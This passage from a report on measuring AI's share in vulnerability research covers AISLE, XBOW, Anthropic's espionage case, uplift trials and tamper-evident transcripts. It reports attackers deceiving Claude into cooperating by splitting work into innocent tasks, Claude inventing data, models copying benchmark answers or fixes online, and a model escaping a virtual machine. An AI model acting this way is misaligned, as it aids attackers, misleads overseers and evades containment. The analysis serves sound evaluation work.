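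These can all be true at once. OpenSSL credits whoever sent the report, and AISLE may well have a system that forms the hypotheses without help. But AISLE also thanks four researchers for "contributing to these discoveries" without explaining what they contributed. They may have built the analyser, rejected bad candidates, written the proofs of concept or only sent the emails. OpenSSL's leaders praised the quality of the reports, but that quality could come from the analyser, the four researchers or both.

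People's role in the later stages is clearer. AISLE describes the maintainers' knowledge as essential for validating the findings and developing robust fixes, and OpenSSL assigned the severity ratings. So AISLE's case for autonomy depends on the hypothesis, and perhaps the proof of concept, where its account has the least detail about what people did.

The patches show how much the wording matters. AISLE says that, for five of the twelve flaws, OpenSSL directly incorporated fixes that AISLE's analyser recommended. OpenSSL's list also credits people at AISLE with the fixes for five flaws, in one case jointly with Neil Horman. The list is good evidence that fixes from AISLE went into the library, but it doesn't show whether the model or the staff wrote them, or how much anyone edited them first.

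OpenSSL rated all five of those flaws as low severity. People outside AISLE developed the fixes for the only high-severity flaw and the only moderate one. "AI patched five of twelve flaws" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, though AISLE says its proposals at least informed the other fixes.

According to OpenSSL's advisory (2026), Stanislav Fort of AISLE reported the moderate flaw on 11 September 2025, a researcher called Hamza at Metadust independently reported it on 14 October, and AISLE sent a follow-up report in November. AISLE reported it first, so its claim to have found all twelve stands. But outsiders cannot tell what the follow-up added, or whether a person or the analyser produced it.

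AISLE's later account of its work on OpenSSL has the same ambiguity. In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort reports that five of the seven flaws OpenSSL fixed in April came from AISLE's autonomous system, and that half of the findings shipped with "AISLE-authored fixes". That phrase could mean that the model wrote the patch, an employee wrote it, or both contributed. A contribution statement for each flaw would resolve this, and would give attackers almost no new information because the fixes are already public.

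### XBOW's autonomous reports

XBOW sells an AI system that tests websites for flaws. In 2025 the company entered the system on HackerOne, which hosts organisations' bug-bounty programmes, and it reached the top of the US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as fully autonomous and needing no human input.

The same article describes a lot of human input. XBOW's staff built a scoring system to pick promising targets from the hundreds of thousands available. They used language models and some manual work to interpret each programme's rules, though one programme still removed XBOW because it did not allow automatic scanners. They also built the checks that confirm a finding, such as opening the website in a browser to see whether the attack ran. Although XBOW calls all its findings "fully automated", its security team reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's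 policy on automated tools.

"Autonomous" is probably a fair word for the work between choosing a website and producing a candidate vulnerability, but it describes the whole effort poorly. A leaderboard ranking reflects the whole effort, including the choice of targets, and choosing good ones helps anyone rank higher.

XBOW presents the review as a formality, and it may have been one, but readers can't tell without knowing how many findings the reviewers stopped or rewrote. XBOW submitted about 1,060 reports to HackerOne. The reviewers could have reached that number by stopping 10 of 1,070 findings, which would mean the system did nearly all the filtering, or by stopping 3,940 of 5,000, which would mean the reviewers did.

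The outcomes of XBOW's 1,044 reports suggest that the human review may have been light. The organisations that received them had fixed 130 and accepted another 303, while 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative" (needing no fix), 36 were not applicable and 158 still awaited a decision. A strict human filter would presumably have caught more of the 245 informative or inapplicable reports. XBOW notes that many of the informative reports conflicted with programme-specific rules, which its reviewers could easily have missed. The breakdown also contradicts the article's statement elsewhere that the programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

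By August XBOW had also topped the global ranking, and its description had softened. Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, still took the result as proof that an AI can perform at the highest level of security research, but added that XBOW "augments teams" and isn't meant to replace researchers. The HackerOne reports hadn't changed, so a stage-by-stage statement of what the AI and people did would have been the same in both months.

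### "80–90%" of an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a handful of them. People repeated the figure of 80–90% for AI's share, but they kept changing what it was a share of.

Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), gives the AI's share as a percentage of "tactical operations" and, a few pages later, of "all tactical work". It also puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic's shorter announcement gives the AI's share as a percentage of "the campaign", and Fortune's coverage (2025) gives it as a percentage of the work done in the attack.

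Claude's share of the tactical operations is different from its share of the whole campaign, which also includes the strategy that people supplied. People picked the targets, built the framework that ran Claude, and tricked the model into cooperating by posing as a legitimate security firm.

Even with the subject fixed, a percentage needs a unit. If $A$ is the amount the AI did and $H$ the amount people did, the AI's share is

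$$s = \frac{A}{A+H}$$

and $A$ and $H$ have to be amounts of the same thing, such as hours, steps or decisions. Anthropic says that it based its figure on tempo, request volumes and activity patterns, but not which unit it used or how it combined them.

The full report gives timelines for two example operations, which is enough detail to try some units. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. The AI's share is as follows.

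| Unit | Exploiting a flaw | Extracting data |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Steps listed in the report | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Approvals to go ahead | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The low end of the time range pairs Claude's shortest time with the person's longest, and the high end pairs Claude's longest with the person's shortest. Counting steps gives a result within Anthropic's range in both examples, but this may be a coincidence, because the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the work. Counting individual requests would bring Claude's share close to 100%, since Claude made thousands at the peak of the attack. Anthropic first described these as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

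If the AI's share of the work is measured in hours, it depends on how fast the model runs. If Claude takes two hours over the data and the person takes 20 minutes, the AI's share is 86%. If a faster model does the same job in one hour, its share drops to 75%, although the division of labour hasn't changed. Many readers will also assume that machine hours show how long the job would have taken a person, which they don't.

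Counting decisions gives the opposite impression from counting hours. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, or to choose which data to steal. By that measure, people kept control of the whole operation. The human hours are useful for judging how many skilled hackers such a campaign requires, while the decisions are more relevant to whether AI can run one unsupervised.

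Another problem with $H$ is that Anthropic, as it concedes, can see only how the group used Claude. It would have missed most of the time people spent building the framework, checking results elsewhere or using the stolen access, which the group apparently handed to other teams. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to validate its results carefully. If they did this outside Claude, the human share is too low.

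The percentage is the weakest part of an otherwise good account. The full report describes what Claude did and where people stepped in for each of six phases, which is close to a contribution statement. Anthropic could have improved the account, without helping attackers, by reporting the number of human messages in each campaign and the number of times an operator refused a request to proceed.

Critics of Anthropic's report mostly asked for indicators of compromise, the traces that let defenders recognise the same intruder in their own systems. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont faulted Anthropic for publishing none. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". They were right that defenders needed those traces, and publishing them would have helped outsiders confirm that the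 attacks happened. But an address or a malicious file looks the same whether a person or a model used it, so outsiders would have learned little from the traces about the AI's share of the work and would learn much more from the session logs.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubts the autonomy itself and refuses to believe that attackers can get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic answers that the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and lied about its purpose, which is plausible. The UK institute's tests in 2026, in which models worked through simulated networks unaided, also make the autonomy easier to believe, although most of those models were newer and stronger than anything the attackers could have used in 2025.

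## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

A contribution statement can show that a model wrote the input that crashed Ana and Ben's image library, but not whether Ana would have found the same flaw with a fuzzer and another week. A model can do nearly all the work and still make little difference if the team had other ways to find the flaw, while a single suggestion can make a big difference if it sends a stuck researcher to the right file.

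Uplift is a difference between two outcomes. If $Y_1$ is what a team achieves with the AI, and $Y_0$ is what the same team would have achieved without it on the same target and in the same time, then

$$U = Y_1 - Y_0$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes. Once Ana has used a model to find the flaw, she can't search for it again as if she didn't know where it was. Every claim of uplift therefore needs a counterfactual baseline, which is a measurement or estimate of $Y_0$, and the claim can be no more reliable than that baseline.

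### Six baselines

The table lists the usual baselines, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Baseline | What it compares | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | People with AI and people without it, where chance decides who gets it | Needs many participants, and those without AI may use it anyway | High |
| Conventional tools at equal cost | An AI search and an ordinary search of the same code | Hard to make the two efforts truly equal | Moderate to high |
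| Older or cheaper model | Two models in the same scaffold with the same budget | Says nothing about working without AI | Low to moderate |
| Planted flaws | Flaws found and flaws known to be there | Planted flaws may be unlike real ones | Moderate |
| Past record | The same team before and after it had the AI | Other things changed too | Low |
| Own estimate | What happened and what participants think would have happened | People misjudge this badly | Almost nothing |

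The order isn't absolute. A trial with ten participants can easily be weaker evidence than a careful search at equal cost.

An equal-cost baseline for Anthropic's OpenBSD search would mean spending the same $20,000 on fuzzing and expert time, on the same version of the code, and counting the bugs found. Both budgets have to include human hours, or the method that needs more help from people will look cheaper than it is.

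Researchers can use an older model as the baseline and randomly assign participants to the older or newer one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This is a 1.8-times speed-up over working with Opus 4.6, not over working without AI.

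DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which automated systems had to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew which ones each system missed and could calculate a false-negative rate, which Cloudflare could not give for its own code. But if a system finds 70% of the planted flaws, somebody still has to run a fuzzer or an older system on the same code as a baseline to learn what the AI added.

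### Why a participant's own estimate comes last

The best evidence on self-estimates comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

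The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

The developers predicted an $S$ of −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. The measured value was +19%, so AI had slowed them down. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have thought they finished in 48 minutes when they had taken 71. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction in time, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

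The developers also reported their own hours on each task, and Becker and colleagues used those reports to calculate the 19%. So the trial shows that people can't say how long they would have worked under the other condition, which a self-estimate of uplift depends on, but it doesn't show that they can't say how long they did work.

The study used early-2025 models, so its result is little evidence about today's models. METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more).

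METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The missing people and tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR believes the true speed-up is larger than its estimate. Security researchers who now use models every day would presumably be just as reluctant to join a comparison group.

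The developers' impression in the first trial was off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 divided by 0.80). An error of that size could make a real speed-up of 1.3 times feel like nearly twofold, but it couldn't by itself produce the tenfold gains that Anthropic's partners reported. Those partners may still have changed their staffing, searched more code or counted candidates. In a report on its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) sensibly calls surveys in general a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

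### Guidelines for randomised trials

Random assignment deals with most of these problems if the researchers do it properly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, gives 33 guidelines for trials that grant or deny people access to AI. They rest on five principles, which are easiest to understand as questions about a trial in security:

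1. Construct validity: does the outcome measure the ability in the claim? A count of crashes doesn't measure skill at finding vulnerabilities.
2. Internal validity: did access to the AI cause the difference? If people in the comparison group use AI anyway, the trial will understate the effect.
3. External validity: which people, tasks and models does the result cover? Students solving short puzzles may tell us little about professionals examining a browser.
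4. Statistical conclusion validity: how large is the effect, and how uncertain is the estimate?
5. Transparency, repeatability and verification: can outsiders see what the researchers did, and get the same result?

Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. For example, a perfectly randomised trial with a poor outcome measure gives a reliable estimate of the AI's effect on the wrong outcome.

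Before the trial, researchers should register a plan with a single primary outcome, define the comparison condition, and measure each participant's skill and experience with AI. The comparison could be no tool, the usual tools, a different tool, or the same interface with its AI features switched off. During the trial, researchers should keep the model version fixed and log who actually uses the model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people in the same room can also share a model's output with each other. Afterwards, graders should score the work without knowing which group produced it.

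The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people in the AI group who never opened the model. Leaving those people out would remove the least motivated participants from only one group, making the comparison unfair.

The paper also gives a template for wording the result. Researchers have to state the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison used, and the period. They should then add that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the trial supports.

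Under the most demanding guideline, new claims about AI's effects should have a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI made no difference.) The guidelines also recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the 0.005 threshold, a trial needs roughly 170 to 300 people in each group, which is more than most security teams could recruit.

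That is a reasonable bar for announcing that AI causes an improvement, but failing to meet it would be a bad reason to leave a smaller trial unpublished. The guidelines allow for this by having researchers treat p-values as a continuous scale and call weaker evidence "suggestive". The guidelines are also new. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and the history of CONSORT is a reason not to assume that it does.

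### Randomised trials in security

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. From September 2025 to January 2026, the trial gave 157 people practice challenges that included finding and exploiting flaws. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

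On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 157 participants. If half of them were novices, for example, the margin of error on the 18-point increase could be as much as 22 points either way.

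The more informative result within the trial is that novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave them enough basic skill and motivation to start, but did not help consistently at every step.

They also report that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither figure was statistically significant. Both also cover only people who finished, so the comparison is no longer randomized. If AI helped weaker novices finish, the novices who finished with AI were on average less able than those who finished without it, and 2.2 would be too low an estimate of the speedup.

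Safeguards also affected the result. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the help people could get from models that sometimes refused requests.

Its results were also soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models available by April 2026. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The earlier study's human participants had eight hours and 2025 chatbots.

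The old comparison group is still useful here because almost nobody in it had completed the harder chains without AI. $Y_0$ was therefore close to zero, and the agents' success is good evidence of a large effect on these tasks. Sperisen and colleagues also conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible because their prompts contained no real security knowledge, but researchers typed those prompts and dealt with processes that hung. A trial that gave Claude Code to novices would show whether they can complete the chains too.

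During testing, one model used progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Researchers who repeat such tests without resetting the target between runs may credit the second model with the first one's work.

A trial of defensive work found clearer gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps administrators control who can log in to an organisation's systems and under what conditions. They recruited 162 freelance administrators and gave 79 of them the AI agent. Over four tasks, administrators with the agent scored an average of 2.66 out of 4, 48% higher than the 1.80 scored by those without it.

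The size of the speedup depends on how it is defined. The group with the agent took 40.4 minutes on average and the other group took 61.9, a reduction of 35%. Bono and colleagues report 43% because they estimate how much longer the comparison group would have needed to reach the same accuracy. That adjustment is sensible, since people can finish quickly by giving up, but it relies on a statistical model, while the 35% comes directly from the average times.

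Microsoft employees ran this trial of their own company's product in a simulated organisation. The comparison group could use any other AI tool, so the 48% is the gain from adding this agent to the other tools people had. By chance, the comparison group also had 20 people with one to three years' experience, while the other group had only 8. Bono and colleagues tested whether experience affected the results and found a significant effect on only one of the accuracy scores.

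A third design needs fewer people because each participant works under both conditions. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), participants patch two vulnerable programs by hand and two with a language model, and across the group, each program is patched both ways. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill. The experiment also runs hidden tests on each final patch, so participants can't score well with fixes that pass only the visible tests.

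A large contest is not a controlled trial if teams choose for themselves whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event in which 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The teams chose which category to enter, and people who can connect an AI agent to a hacking platform are probably more skilled and committed than the average entrant. The gap narrowed among higher-ranked teams, which is consistent with that explanation. Some of the 27-percentage-point gap may be due to AI, but the contest doesn't measure how much.

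Other studies make different comparisons. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran AI agents on the same challenges that people were solving with an AI assistant. Comparing the two sets of results shows what people add to the AI. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with people on identical programs, which shows whether an agent could replace a person but not how much it would help one.

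### Nine of twenty against four of twenty

Suppose 40 junior developers each have four hours to find a planted flaw in the same program, and 20 of them, chosen at random, work with a model. Nine of the 20 with the model succeed (45%), compared with four of the 20 without it (20%), a difference of 25 percentage points.

The approximate 95% confidence interval for a difference between two proportions is

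$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}}$$

With $p_1 = 0.45$, $p_0 = 0.20$ and 20 people in each group, this gives

$$0.25 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2475}{20} + \frac{0.16}{20}} = 0.25 \pm 0.28$$

The interval runs from −3 to 53 points, so the data are compatible with a model that does slight harm and with one that enables about half of all the developers to succeed when they would otherwise have failed.

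This result is weak evidence that the model helped. If the model had made no difference, the same 13 people would have succeeded in either group, and dividing all 40 at random would still have put nine or more of those 13 in the AI group about 9% of the time.

The team can fairly write: "We gave 40 junior developers four hours to find one planted flaw. Of the 20 who used model M, 9 found it, compared with 4 of the 20 who used ordinary tools and web search. The difference of 25 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 53) suggests a benefit but does not establish one."

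The success rate was 2.25 times as high with AI, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 6, so the team should not write that AI "more than doubled" the rate. The team also should not write that AI had no effect, because the trial was far too small to rule out a large one. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the confidence interval for the difference would be about 12 to 38 percentage points, and the team could say that the model helped with this task.

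The trial would have needed about 52 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points at the usual 5% threshold, or 87 at the stricter threshold in the guidelines. Giving the original 40 people five flaws each would help somewhat, but less than recruiting 200 people, because a developer who is good at finding one flaw is likely to be good at finding the others.

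*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller trial, in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to carry out a standard procedure on harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three with only the internet.

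Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for such studies, and that researchers should record in detail where people get stuck. This is good advice for finding out how AI helps, but it doesn't measure how much, so a company that follows it can't report a headline figure. They also recommend choosing a task that few people can complete without AI, which applies to any trial. If most of the comparison group succeeds, there is little room to measure uplift.

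*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is a good model for wording an uncertain result because it doesn't report its main estimate alone. It estimates that AI made success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, gives a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and concludes that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit.

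### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Most claims about security research use weaker comparisons than these. Mozilla's count of 271 Firefox flaws makes Mythos Preview look like a huge advance partly because an earlier Claude model found far fewer. Even if both counts are correct, they may not measure the difference between the models.

The second search came later, and by then the scaffold, the number of runs and the hours that engineers spent may all have changed. These factors multiply, so if a new model finds twice as many flaws per run, a better scaffold doubles that, and the team does two and a half times as many runs, the total rises tenfold although the model is only twice as good. The order of the searches could also have lowered Mythos's total, because the earlier model may already have removed the easiest flaws.

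Mozilla or Anthropic could separate these effects by running the older model in the newer scaffold, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget. This would show how many of the 271 the older model could also have found. Anthropic's test of Firefox exploits, described earlier, compares two models on the same task, so it is much better evidence that Mythos is the stronger model, though only at exploiting flaws.

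Neither comparison involves people working without AI. In Mozilla's case, it is fair to say that Mythos found far more flaws in Firefox than an earlier model did, but not to attribute the whole increase to Mythos.

### AISLE's small models

AISLE, the company behind the twelve OpenSSL findings, argued the opposite. It gave small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws described in Anthropic's Mythos announcement, and found that the models could recognise those flaws too. If so, Mythos might add little to what defenders already had.

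The obvious objection is that somebody had picked out the relevant code. As Heelan's experiment with o3 showed, that makes the task much easier.

False alarms widen the gap. A small model might always flag a serious flaw but also raise a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. It would score 100% on a test containing only the flawed function. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, it would produce about 500 false alarms and one real finding. A fairer test would include the fixed version of each flawed function, along with many ordinary functions, and report how often the model raises a false alarm.

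AISLE's result still makes it less likely that understanding these flaws requires a frontier model, and it suggests that a good scaffold could take over choosing what to read. Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, in which extra context helped weaker models most, provides similar evidence. But AISLE sells such a scaffold, just as Anthropic sells the model. A convincing demonstration would have a small model start from the whole program and find the flaws at a comparable total cost, including the cost of checking.

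### Discoveries that happen once

A researcher who finds a flaw shouldn't have to run a trial before reporting it. A single, unplanned discovery has no comparison group, but this limits only what the researcher can say about uplift.

A flaw's age is one piece of evidence available afterwards. The OpenBSD bug had survived for 27 years, so nothing people did in that time had led to a fix. This is a loose baseline, because nobody knows how many people had looked at those lines or with what tools. Long survival is stronger evidence in code that experts have searched heavily than in a plugin that nobody had examined.

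The researcher can also run a fuzzer or an older model on the same version of the code. This is worthwhile but biased in the AI's favor, because the test starts from something the AI is already known to have found. Suppose a program has 40 flaws and two equally good tools each find 20 of them at random. If the second tool is tested only on the flaws the first one found, the first will score 20 out of 20 and the second about 10. A fair comparison requires running both tools afresh and counting everything each one finds.

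A team that expects to make many discoveries can get a better comparison by randomising its targets. It could list 40 similar projects, randomly assign 20 to an AI-assisted search and 20 to its usual methods, and spend the same amount on each. METR's developer trial randomised programming tasks in much the same way. The team needs no extra participants, but it has to keep using its usual methods on half of the projects during the trial.

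Until then, the wording should match the comparison that the team actually has.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One discovery and no comparison | "We found this flaw while using model M. We do not know whether we would have found it without the model." |
| A long-lived flaw in well-studied code | "Model M found a flaw that had gone unfixed for 27 years." |
| Repeated runs of two models in one scaffold | "M found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and the older model in none of 100." |
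| An equal-cost search with a fuzzer | "For the same budget, M found 12 confirmed vulnerabilities in this program and the fuzzer found 5." |
| A randomised trial | The difference, its interval, the people, the task and the comparison condition |

The wording in the first row would suit Otto, the reporter who found a WordPress flaw with two chatbots. "I could not have done this without AI" may well be true of him, but it is his own estimate of $Y_0$, and he should present it as one.

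## Keeping, releasing and redacting transcripts

Readers have to take most of the disclosures described so far on trust. When Ana and Ben state that Ana asked for memory errors and gave no other hint, a transcript lets somebody check that claim. But a transcript can also contain a client's source code, a working password or a stranger's medical details, so a team has to plan what to record before it starts and decide afterwards who may see the transcript.

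### What a complete record contains

A complete record covers the whole search, including the runs that found nothing.

| Part of the record | What a reader can check with it | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered list of every run, with its outcome | How many runs failed | What part the AI did, and at what cost |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) and opening request | Whether people pointed the model at the answer | What part the AI did |
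| Model identifier and settings for each call | Whether the team switched models midway | What part the AI did |
| Tool calls and their outputs | Whether the test really ran, and whether the model looked anything up | Whether the finding is real and new |
| Human messages | Where people corrected or redirected the model | What part the AI did |
| Timestamps | Pauses in which people may have done some of the work | What part the AI did |

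Tool calls can reveal things that a final answer does not show. The US standards agency NIST reviewed transcripts of models attempting the 40 security puzzles in a benchmark called Cybench. It found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. NIST also notes that, on a benchmark in which agents fix old bugs in real projects, users caught agents searching the project's history for information from after the fix. If a model credited with discovering a security flaw had done the same, it would have read about the flaw rather than discovered it.

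Transcripts are least useful for judging what difference the AI made, because they don't show what would have happened without it. In a controlled trial, though, they show who in the AI group used the model and what they asked it.

### What a transcript can miss

A genuine transcript can mislead if the team leaves out the others. Publishing only the one successful run from Anthropic's OpenBSD search would have done this. The numbered list of runs guards against such omissions, and the provider's invoice is an easy way to check the list. If the transcripts add up to 40 million tokens and the invoice to 400 million, nine tenths of the work is missing, unless the team used the same account for something else.

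A log is also an ordinary file, so anyone can delete a hint from it afterwards without leaving a trace.

Human work done away from the model leaves no trace in a transcript either. Ana could read the library's code for two days, then ask the model to look at one suspicious function. The transcript would show the model finding the flaw at its first attempt. The security consultancy Trail of Bits gives a more innocent example from a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of a virtual machine meant to contain it. The engineer's main job was to restart the computer by hand when the model froze it. A transcript would show the pause but not the person who ended it. Only a contribution statement can record that person's work, though timestamps at least help a reader see where to ask about it.

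Several commercial models also show customers only a summary of their reasoning. The summary may omit the most important step, such as the model recognising the flaw from its training data. Even the full reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A team should state whether its transcripts contain full or summarised reasoning, and readers should give more weight to the tool calls, which record what the model did.

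### Making records harder to alter

The scaffold should log each event as it happens, number every run before it begins, and keep the log on a machine that the model can't reach. A run that crashes will then still appear in the log. Teams that reconstruct the record afterwards tend to lose parts of it, as Heelan did when he deleted the file of code he had given to o3.

To make later editing visible, a team can use a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes at all. The scaffold combines each new entry $m_i$ with the previous fingerprint:

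$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of text end to end. Changing entry 40 would change $h_{40}$ and every fingerprint after it. If the team publishes the latest fingerprint each evening, it can't later rewrite that day's log without detection.

Publishing a log's fingerprint takes almost no effort, but it proves only that nobody has changed the log since then. A dishonest team could invent entries before hashing them, or keep several hash chains and reveal only the most flattering one. Hiding chains is much harder if the team announces a single chain before the first run and records every run in it.

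Signatures from the model's provider would be stronger. The provider would sign each request and response together with the model's identifier and the time, and anyone could check the signature against the provider's public key. This would rule out invented responses but not hints disguised as tool outputs, because the customer's scaffold sends those outputs to the model, and the provider can't tell whether a tool produced them or a person typed them. As of December 2026, no major model company appears to offer signed transcripts as a standard service.

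The closest existing technology is attestation. A processor runs software in a sealed area, computes fingerprints of that software and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Trail of Bits explains that a verifier must compare the fingerprints with those of known software, since a fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the code is trustworthy. Meta's WhatsApp uses such hardware for private AI processing, but its attestation left out some configuration files, so an attacker could have inserted malicious code while the attestation stayed valid.

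Researchers have also built a device for under $200 that defeats the integrity protection of several of these processors. Using it requires physical access to the server, so it is a serious worry when the person making the claim owns the machine but a small one when a large provider runs the model.

### The 1Password patches

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn from released data. On 6 August, the password manager company 1Password published its new research unit's first study, on how well AI models repair vulnerabilities. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes the experiment, and 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises it.

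The team chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each official fix touched several files, functions or code paths. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the team chose recent flaws so that the models would not remember the fixes from training.

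Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix all six flaws in three working modes, with nine prompts and 20 attempts at each combination. That makes

$$2 \times 6 \times 3 \times 9 \times 20 = 6{,}480$$

patches. 1Password reported that 26.0% were clean, meaning that they removed the vulnerability without breaking or materially changing anything else. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both. The clean rate was 31% when the model received only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong.

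These percentages cover 6,080 of the 6,480 patches in the released dataset. 1Password left the other 400 out of its results because an automated search of the transcripts found signs that the model had looked up the official fix. Excluding them makes little difference to the headline rate of 26.0%, or about 1,581 clean patches. Including them would give 24.4% if none were clean and 30.6% if all were. A reader would need the transcripts to check the 400 decisions, because a copied fix and an original one can look identical.

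Trail of Bits reviewed the code and data and, on 15 September, called the headline misleading. Two of the nine prompts, which produced 22% of the data, included instructions to apply the wrong fix. In one of the three modes, which produced 36% of the data, the model was not allowed to build or run the code. Trail of Bits excluded those trials and the flagged ones, then looked at the recorded test results for the rest.

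| | 1Password | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 6,080, under all conditions | 3,067, in which the model could run code and nobody had ordered a wrong fix |
| Meaning of success | The vulnerability is gone and nothing else has broken or materially changed | The exploit supplied by the researchers no longer works |
| Evidence | Grades given by the two models | Recorded test results |
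| Result | 26.0% | 2,634 patches, or 86% |

Both figures can be right, because they count different trials and define success differently. The difference in definition matters more. Even if all 1,581 clean patches came from the 3,067 trials that Trail of Bits kept, the clean rate in those trials would be only 52%. So in at least 1,053 of them (34%), the patch blocked the exploit but wasn't clean by 1Password's grading. Of the 60 percentage points between the two results, better working conditions can account for at most 26, and the easier definition of success accounts for the rest.

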